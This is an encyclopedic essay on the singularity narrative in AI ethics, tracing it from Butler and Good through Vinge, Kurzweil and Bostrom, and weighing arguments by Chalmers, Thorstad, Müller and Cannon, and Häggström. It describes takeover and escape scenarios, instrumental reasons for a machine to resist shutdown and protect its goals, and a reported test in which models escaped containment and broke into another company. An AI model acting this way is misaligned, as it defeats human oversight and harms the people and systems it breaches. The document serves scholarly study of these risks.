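# The singularity narrative in public debate about AI ethics

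## The idea of machines that design better machines

The singularity narrative describes a future in which machines improve their own design until they far surpass people and change or end human control. It developed in speculative fiction and speculative science, and several of the people who shaped it worked in both. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some quantity grows without limit and the usual equations stop working. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), it means a point at which people can no longer make reliable forecasts because something more intelligent than they are has taken over invention.

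AI ethics, the field that studies how people ought to build and use such machines, has never settled what to do with this account. Some philosophers think a machine beyond human control is the largest moral question the technology raises. Critics reply that the story draws attention away from damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination and loss of work, or that it hides the engineers and companies behind the machines. Other scholars defend the fiction as a way of thinking about choices before anyone has to make them. They all have roughly the same sequence of events in mind:

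1. People build a machine that is as good as they are at designing machines.
2. That machine designs a better designer.
3. The better designer does the same, and the rounds go faster and faster.
4. People lose control of events, or change so much that "people" is no longer quite the word.

Researchers call this repeated redesign recursive self-improvement. An AI system helps build a better successor, which then does the same. Definitions differ on how much humans may be involved. The process is expected to cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating growth in ability, and to produce a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Few versions of the story contain all four steps, and one of the oldest contains little besides the last.

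### From Butler's letter to Good's ultraintelligent machine

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The writer, the English author Samuel Butler, applied Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines. He argued that machines had descended from the lever as animals had from simpler animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. Butler asked what creature would succeed humanity as master of the earth, and answered, "We are ourselves creating our own successors." He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and that the machines would treat them kindly because they needed human help. He nevertheless ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if readers found this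 impossible, their servitude had already begun.

Butler did not imagine machines designing other machines. He granted that machinery already helped to make machinery, and he joked about the courtship of steam engines, but he expected machines to depend on people for their reproduction for as far ahead as he could imagine. In his letter, humans do all the inventing and so create their own masters. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, lists the letter first, as a warning of existential risk. That term covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Only the second meaning fits the letter, because Butler's humans survive, and he thought they would probably be better off, but they no longer decide anything.

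The idea of machines that do their own inventing had appeared in fiction by August 1932, when the magazine *Amazing Stories* ran John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution*. The story is set in 2538, when machines do the work and some two million people live mostly in idleness. After aliens attack, nearly all the machines in the laboratories join to build a single new one, F-1, with centuries of science in its memory, and finish it in a day. F-1 builds a smaller and abler machine, F-2, and wrecks itself in the effort. The others could repair F-1, but F-2 tells them not to because "my type is better." F-2 then builds a being of pure force whose mind it cannot read. Roal, a scientist and one of the last two humans alive, explains that the future belongs to this lineage because life needs thousands of years for each step of its evolution, while a machine can take one overnight.

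The story contains the first three steps, twenty-seven years before the earliest scientific statement of an intelligence explosion on Muehlhauser's timeline. But it ends differently, with aliens killing the people while the machines fight to save them and fail. The machines also have human help with their inventions. F-1's discovery starts from Roal's hunch about the hydrogen atom, which F-1 admits no one could have reached by logic.

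Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, raised the loss of control to machines in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". Once machine thinking had started, he said, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take over. He referred his audience to *Erewhon* (1872), the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter and which depicts such a takeover. Turing thought machines would get ahead because they do not die and can sharpen their wits on one another. He did not describe them designing better machines. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann had come closer to this idea in 1949, in lectures that Muehlhauser quotes. Von Neumann reasoned that a machine below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that level, the process can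 become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on German codes under Turing during the Second World War, combined these ideas in a paper published in 1959 and a fuller version three years later. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of a baby Newton for a little more money. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine,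 under the control of the United Nations, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

The most widely quoted version came next, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Philosophers have since turned these few sentences into a formal argument whose premises can be disputed separately.

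Good was hopeful in 1965, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. Five years later he was warier. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be well paid, then replace them with robots. It could also make its opponents look ridiculous and, if necessary, have them imprisoned. Good hoped that people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose.

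### Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom

The idea of runaway progress has a separate history from the idea of clever machines. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. In 1958, a colleague of von Neumann recalled a conversation in which he spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary human technology.

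Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, introduced the term "singularity" in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, tying it to superhuman minds. In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* entry for *Singularity* quotes the passage, in which Vinge compares the coming change to the centre of a black hole. He wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it makes realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible.

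Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He listed four routes: computers that become "awake", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He praised Good for having "captured the essence of the runaway" but disagreed with him about control, arguing that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

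Vinge argued that people could not keep a superintelligent machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, some piece of "helpful advice" to the masters would lead to the prisoner's escape. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it weaker, and a competitor would build the stronger one. Fisher and Severini identify competition as the new element in 1993. On this view, the economic and military gains are so large that a ban only determines who builds the machine first. That is a claim about firms and armies, and a reader could accept everything Vinge wrote about machines and still doubt it.

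Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If engineers could not automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware requires, performance would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil presents the narrative as a law of history. He argues that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-curve, but the next one starts where the last ended and climbs more steeply, so the sequence adds up to steady exponential growth. Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil extends this "Law of Accelerating Returns" back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence, and how critics accuse him of religious argument. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, gives his dates as 2029 for a machine that passes as human in a conversation test and 2045 for the singularity.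 It treats the merger of people with machines as a softer ending that Kurzweil adopted in 2024. Fisher and Severini find the fusion of human and artificial intelligence already in his 2005 book, and they are the better guide because they follow that book closely. In either account, Kurzweil's fourth step is a change that people undergo and mostly welcome.

In 2009 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote that humanity would be transformed only if present technological trends continued and superintelligence was feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but neither was guaranteed. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how such a system might arise, how it might behave and how it might threaten humanity. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book as a study of the risks AI may pose to civilisation. The debate had moved from prophecy to risk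 assessment, though Fisher and Severini suspect that some of the old inevitability survives in Bostrom's reasoning.

Good expected machines more intelligent than humans by 1978, and later by the end of the twentieth century. Neither forecast came true. Vinge said that he would be surprised if such machines came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has about four years left.

### Stories of self-design and stories of revolt

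Stories about killer machines follow two different plots, which people who discuss AI and fiction tend to group together. In a self-design story, a machine escapes human control because it or another machine has made it more capable, whereas the machines in a revolt story turn on their makers with only the abilities those makers gave them.

*R.U.R.*, the 1921 Czech play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", is about a revolt by factory-made workers. These robots are closer to living things than to metal, and Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021) cites a letter in which Čapek insisted on "biological machines". They kill every human being but one, then discover that they cannot make more robots, let alone better ones, because someone has burned the formula. Similarly, HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills astronauts during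 a mission but never builds or improves anything.

Self-improvement is central to D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*. The United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and the American machine links up with its Soviet counterpart and improves itself enough to take control of the planet. Four years earlier, Good had imagined the same link, perhaps by satellite, and expected the two machines to "decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He cheerfully called this a possible route to world government. It is unclear whether Jones knew Good's essay.

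In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the Turing police exist to stop AI systems from making themselves more intelligent, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Wintermute, the AI at the centre of the plot, evades them by hiring human criminals to remove the locks that keep it from merging with its twin.

*The Terminator*, from the same year, is harder to classify, but it is mainly a story of machine revolt. Skynet, an American defence computer, becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. No machine designs a better one beforehand, and the script does not explain how Skynet became intelligent. Machines later build other machines in automated factories, but they do so to fight the war they have already started. The 1991 sequel comes closer to the idea of self-improvement. Its dialogue describes Skynet learning at a "geometric rate"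 once it is running, but human engineers do the important design work, developing Skynet's technology from the remains of a machine that came back from the future.

The Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the intelligence explosion, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction because it assumes that machines would develop something like a primate's resentment of low rank. The group worried instead that AI systems would be indifferent to people and might divert scarce resources that people need to live. Critics who laugh at Skynet therefore don't address this concern, and supporters who illustrate it with a picture of Skynet encourage the confusion.

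Theorists and storytellers influenced each other. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from the university where Good spent his later career, records that he advised Kubrick on scientific matters for *2001* in 1967. In a passage of the accompanying novel that the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* reproduces, Arthur C. Clarke traces HAL's mind to work in the 1980s, then still in the future, in which Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky show how artificial neural networks can generate themselves and grow much as a human brain does. Virginia Tech wrote, in a post about Good's papers, that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". If so, the influence came from Good's ideas about learning, because the film shows a dangerous computer but not the intelligence explosion that Good named.

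Vinge drew on science fiction for his 1993 essay. Nine of its thirty listed sources are works of fiction, two of them his own. He claimed that recognition of the coming "cataclysm" spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and supported this with four items: a story of his own, his *Omni* column, and fiction by Hannes Alfvén and Greg Bear. This is weak evidence for what scientists or the public believed. He was open about relying on fiction, and suggested that science-fiction writers had felt the impact first, as "an opaque wall across the future", because their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do.

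### Who answers for a machine that a machine designed

Three terms from moral philosophy often come up in arguments about such machines. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and whom others can hold responsible for it, such as a driver who reads a text message at the wheel. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Someone who leaves a dog in a hot car wrongs the dog, though the dog cannot wrong anyone. Responsibility here means having to explain what happened, put it right or take the blame. If a new washing machine floods the flat below because a plumber left the hose loose, the neighbours hold the plumber responsible, not the machine.

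When a washing machine floods a home, one can usually trace the damage to a person who could have foreseen and prevented it, such as the owner, the plumber, the manufacturer or the engineer who designed the valve. This takes more steps with a self-designing machine, because each round of redesign adds a stage at which no person chose the details. After ten rounds, the engineers who built the original could truthfully say that they did not design the machine that did the harm and do not understand how it works. Responsibility then seems to fall on the machine alone rather than on its makers.

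In a note to his 1962 essay, Good suggested that people will tend to credit a machine with a "judgement" when it reaches a decision whose logic its designers and programmers do not fully understand. He expected such decisions from machines that learn by reinforcement, that is, by reward and correction. On this usage, a machine counts as an agent rather than a tool because its makers do not fully understand its decisions, which is an uncomfortable basis for agency.

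In an earlier story by Campbell, a machine called F-2 tries to create a being of pure force. Its first creation attacks it, so F-2 destroys it and tries again. The second attempt succeeds, and almost the first thing the new being does is reproach F-2: "once you came near destroying all things". It blames the machine that designed it, as people in a workshop would blame a human designer, and not Roal, whose hunch began the series.

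People play a larger role in these texts than that scene implies. In Butler's letter, machines advance because people see an interest in advancing them. Good's machine designs its successor because someone taught it how it was made and then asked it to. Even Vinge, who argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, added that "we are the initiators" and compared the start of the process to the small thing that sets off an avalanche. He meant that people still have some say over the initial conditions, though they may not know which nudge is the right one. He did not extend the comparison to responsibility, but someone who starts an avalanche above a village is responsible for what happens to the village, even though they cannot control the falling rocks.

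Good allowed that machines might feel pleasure and pain. A machine that can suffer is a moral patient, whether or not it can be blamed for what it does. Vinge imagined a safe superintelligence as a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities. In 1970, Good also considered what would happen if machines replaced people but were not conscious. He wrote that their society might carry on in complex and interesting ways with nobody there to be interested.

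### The singularity in the business news

For most of the narrative's history, it was discussed mainly by novelists, mathematicians and a small circle of philosophers. According to the opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, the business world is "not much interested in possible existential singularities far in the ..." and wants software that does jobs better than people. Yet by then Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had announced in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "the takeoff has started".

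His evidence was that researchers now use AI to speed up AI research. He conceded that this differs from a system that rewrites its own code without human help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described economic and physical feedback loops. The economic value of AI pays for more data centres, he said, and robots may soon build other robots, factories and data centres. If researchers could do ten years' work in one year, or in a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would obviously be different.

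Altman kept the term "singularity" and the idea of self-improvement but left out the sudden break. Vinge, who expected the old rules to go "perhaps in the blink of an eye", would hardly have called this a singularity. In Altman's essay, the singularity "happens bit by bit", wonders become routine, and people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. He describes a curve of progress that looks vertical ahead but flat in hindsight. In his account, people do the designing, with machines as assistants, and they keep control provided they solve what he calls the alignment problem, getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term.

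A year later he also left out the qualifications. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast called *Relentless*, released on 25 July 2026, recalling that the moment used to be a lunch-table topic, "in a very not-serious way". Two days later, ABC News covered the remark in a business story, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The reporter explained the term as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself, setting off rapid progress that may be hard to control fully. That explanation contains most of the singularity narrative, but it is the reporter's. In the remarks ABC quoted, Altman neither mentioned self-improvement nor gave any measurement of it. He said only that the moment had come and would be "hugely positive".

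The same article covered a security incident that OpenAI had disclosed days before. During a test, the company's models escaped a closed environment, reached the open internet and broke into another technology company, Hugging Face, to find material that would help them complete the test. ABC News also reported that the stock market and the economy increasingly rely on AI spending, and that employers had attributed thousands of recent job cuts to AI. Altman called the "alternative visions" of unnamed rival companies "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them.

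## The case for putting superintelligence at the centre of AI ethics

Müller (2020) lists nine main debates in the field in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey chapter for a social science handbook. The singularity comes seventh, after privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, deception by robots, and responsibility. People who expect superintelligence object to treating it as one topic among nine. They argue that machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect, that intelligence alone would not make such machines humane, and that humanity could lose everything through a mistake nobody would be able to correct. These claims have different defenders and critics, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another.

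### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, took Good's few sentences about an ultraintelligent machine and turned them into premises that an opponent can attack one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He states three premises, each on the condition that no "defeater", such as a disaster or a ban, gets in the way:

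1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after that.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence, which he calls AI++, before too long unless something prevents it. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for further advances to follow, which is cautious compared with Good or Vinge. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

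Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. He admits that every route to AI had proved surprisingly hard up to then. He leaves consciousness aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

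The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, which engineers can easily improve to produce a more intelligent system. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but he notes that getting better at conceiving them does not make them geniuses. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible either, since a more exact copy is only more like the original. A learning algorithm is more promising, because if one produces human-level AI, engineers can improve the algorithm or extend the training and expect a more intelligent system. An opponent of this step has to hold that human intelligence is close to a limit, or that humans can create intelligence up to exactly their own level and no further, which would be an odd coincidence.

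The third premise makes Good's idea precise. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis. If it holds, the first AI+ can build a successor that exceeds it by as much as it exceeded its own makers. The successor can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to AI++. Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument but says little in its favour. He expects that a 10% gain in ability would produce breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He suggests, for example, that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important.

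The argument can work without a single quantity called intelligence, which some researchers doubt exists. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps its possessor create systems with more of it, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Chalmers grants that the link is an open question. Programming skill might grow explosively without a comparable gain in the ability to wage war or make peace.

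Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, or a simple lack of interest. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People may decide not to build the next system, and AI+ may decide not to build its own replacement. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. That is Vinge's argument from competition, but Chalmers does not conclude that superintelligence is inevitable, which leaves room for ethical debate about whether to stop it.

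### How quickly the successors could follow

Faster machines might also shorten the time between generations. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of this idea by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are machines running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. All the intervals add up to four years.

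The sum has a general form. If the first successor takes 2 years, and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time before, the total in years is

2 + 2*q* + 2*q*² + 2*q*³ + … = 2/(1 − *q*), provided that *q* is less than 1.

At *q* = 0.5, the total is Yudkowsky's four years. At *q* = 0.9, each round is a tenth shorter than the last, and the total is 20 years. If *q* is 1 or more, the rounds never get shorter, and the total is infinite.

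An endless series of machines can therefore fit into a finite time, even if each round is only slightly quicker than the last, though the total time grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. The formula does not include how intelligent the machines are. In Chalmers's example, each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker. Elsewhere he suggests a hundredfold increase as a possible threshold for superintelligence, which would take 49 rounds at 10% a round.

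| *q* | Time for the endless series | Time for 49 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 20 years | 19.9 years |
| 1 | no finite total | 98 years |
| 1.1 | no finite total | about 2,100 years |

Superintelligence does not require a singularity in the mathematical sense. Even without acceleration, 49 rounds of two years each take just under a century. *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's later response to 26 commentaries on his paper, defines a singularity as a rapid increase to far above human intelligence, a definition that does not involve infinity.

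The assumption that *q* stays the same from one round to the next is doubtful. At *q* = 0.5, the nineteenth machine has about two minutes to design, build and test the twentieth. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an endless series, but the time needed to make chips would slow the series long before physical limits did. If a tenth of the first two-year round is spent on manufacturing that greater intelligence cannot speed up, and the rest of the work takes half as long each round, then no round takes less than about ten weeks. At that rate, 49 rounds take a little over 13 years instead of 4, which is still fast enough for Chalmers's conclusion.

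Shrinking gains would be a much bigger problem for the singularity argument. Chalmers raises the possibility that a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Together, these gains would never raise machine intelligence more than about 21% above the starting level, even if infinitely many generations arrived within four years.

### Whether the gains would shrink

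In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through many rounds of self-improvement. To warn against extrapolating from growth curves, he cites a 1960 model of population growth that predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

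Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem, not the researcher. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the last tenth, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster.

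He is also right that the Turing example is weak support for Chalmers's crucial premise. It comes from the earliest days of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it is poor evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. Using it also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

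Falling research productivity does not show that the premise is false. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling while chip research became eighteen times less productive, because companies put vastly more labour and money into it. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and with human researchers it probably is. But people could copy a machine that does research, and Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers in 1985. Progress could still accelerate if that population grew faster than the problems became harder. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. The disagreement is then about which of these rates is higher, and measuring how much AI research machines now do would help more than further discussion of the pond analogy.

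Another of Thorstad's arguments depends on the choice of scale. He cites a 2022 survey that found exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The survey measured chess and Go performance by Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had warned that his own argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, and the same is true of Thorstad's reply.

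Even if Thorstad is right about growth, part of the case for concern survives. People could lose control to a machine much less than a hundred times as intelligent as they are, and nobody knows how large an advantage it would need. But slower growth would give people time to notice and correct mistakes, and the case for urgency depends heavily on them not having that time.

### Why intelligence need not bring good goals

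Superintelligence is more worrying if a machine can be highly intelligent without being wise, and Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't rule this out. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could be very skilled in this way and use its skill only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks that a machine with such a goal would be easier to build than one with human values.

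He allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He does not rule out objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but he replies that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

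*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people who fear hostile AI defend the modest claim that it is possible and then reason as if they had shown that it is likely. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, partly answers this objection. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek some of the same things, because those things are useful for almost any purpose. A machine can do more for its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. For similar reasons, it would tend to protect its goal from alteration, improve its own thinking, develop better technology and acquire resources.

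Modest goals offer limited protection. A machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count again and again, because each check makes success slightly more certain and nothing in its goal counts against using those resources. Good behaviour is also little reassurance if the machine behaves well only because doing so is useful. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people for years, then turn against them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

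The thesis has limits, most of which Bostrom states himself. It applies only to goals that extend some way into the future. A machine with equally powerful rivals may have no unclaimed resources to take, and it may change its own goals so that others will trust it. Together, the two theses support the claim that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would be dangerous. Evidence about engineering is still needed to estimate how often engineers would choose carelessly, or would try to install a good goal and fail.

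### One kind of intelligence or two

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller, who also wrote the handbook survey, and Michael Cannon reduce the argument to two premises, which they think are both true but cannot be combined. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. Escaping human control takes general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

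Müller and Cannon give the example of "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the standard argument, this machine can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the machine the first two thoughts but not the third. Existing Go programs already play better than any human and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing outside the game. A machine that thought about its power supply or its opponent's psychology would have to step back from the task and look at the wider situation. People use the same ability to question their goals. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of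 them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent machine could ask whether its goal was a good one. To answer, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips would therefore ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and keeping the goal nearly always does.

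Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine, devoted to preserving ecosystems, orders the paperclip machine to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the stronger machine will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip machine gives up its goal at once because doing so leads to more paperclips. Even a complete change of goal can thus result from instrumental reasoning, and Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

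He defends the Go player in a similar way. It could consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But for a machine that values only wins at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the thought is false. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to accept it, just as it would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

This is a good answer to the charge of ambiguity, because understanding a moral consideration is different from caring about it. It is less convincing as a prediction. Müller and Cannon point out that humans, the only general intelligences anyone has observed, do revise their goals after thinking about them. Häggström's explanation is that people are unclear about what their final goals are, if they have any. The machines he imagines have one fixed goal and know exactly what it is. The definition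 of superintelligence doesn't guarantee that, and a machine with several vague and conflicting goals might revise them as people do.

Häggström identifies a case in which his reasoning fails. If objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and whoever knows them acts on them, then a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips would abandon that goal. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but he does not give it a probability of zero. He also admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that such final goals can be stable, which the tall order would rule out.

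The practical disagreement is smaller than the logical one. Müller and Cannon still think powerful instrumental systems could do very serious damage if people design or use them badly. They also say that their criticism may be mistaken, and that the existential risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### What people stand to lose

The argument for giving superintelligence priority over other topics rests on the size and permanence of the possible loss. About eight billion people are alive today. On a crude count of lives, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 800 million people, and a 0.1% chance is as bad as eight million deaths. Counting the future generations who would never be born makes these figures much larger. Müller and Cannon have doubts about the argument but agree that a harm this great deserves discussion even if it is very unlikely.

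Permanence matters because people usually learn to manage a technology from their mistakes. Müller observes that policy efforts to control technologies such as nuclear power, cars and plastics have usually come only after some damage. If the damage were human extinction, nobody would be left to make policy. Even if people survived, they might be unable to correct the mistake if the machine had good reasons to resist shutdown and protect its goals. Chalmers points out that when AI systems design improved successors, the values of the first systems may constrain those of later systems, and eventually those of a superintelligence. If so, the most important choices would come before anyone had a superintelligence to study.

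*If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is a recent and extreme statement of the case. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a conflict between people and superintelligent machines as nearly inevitable, and expect people to lose it as easily as the best human chess players lose to computers. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

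"Default" is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's two theses can support on their own. It also requires believing that engineers using anything like present methods will fail to give such a machine safe goals. The argument for giving superintelligence priority does not need this claim. Häggström puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%, in line with an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, and says he is not asking people to act on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

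These percentages are personal judgements that nobody can derive from past cases, and multiplying them by eight billion people gives a figure that is no more reliable. The calculation also omits what an extra year of attention would achieve. Further work on an immense danger may accomplish little, while the same year spent on a discriminatory hiring system might help people immediately. The size of the stakes is a good reason for some ethicists to study superintelligence. But showing that the subject should be at the centre of the field, which critics who call it a distraction deny, requires a further argument about what ethicists' work on it can change.

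Some people in the debate don't assume that the end of humanity would be the worst outcome. Chalmers says that replacing humans with other systems would plausibly be bad from a human point of view, but he sees a case for calling it good overall if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Bostrom has considered what would follow if pleasure were the only good. A superintelligence might then have strong moral reasons to convert all matter, including human bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, he suggested leaving the Milky Way to humans and their descendants. These examples show why some philosophers think the goals of a superintelligence are a problem for ethics as well as engineering.

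### Stories and forecasts

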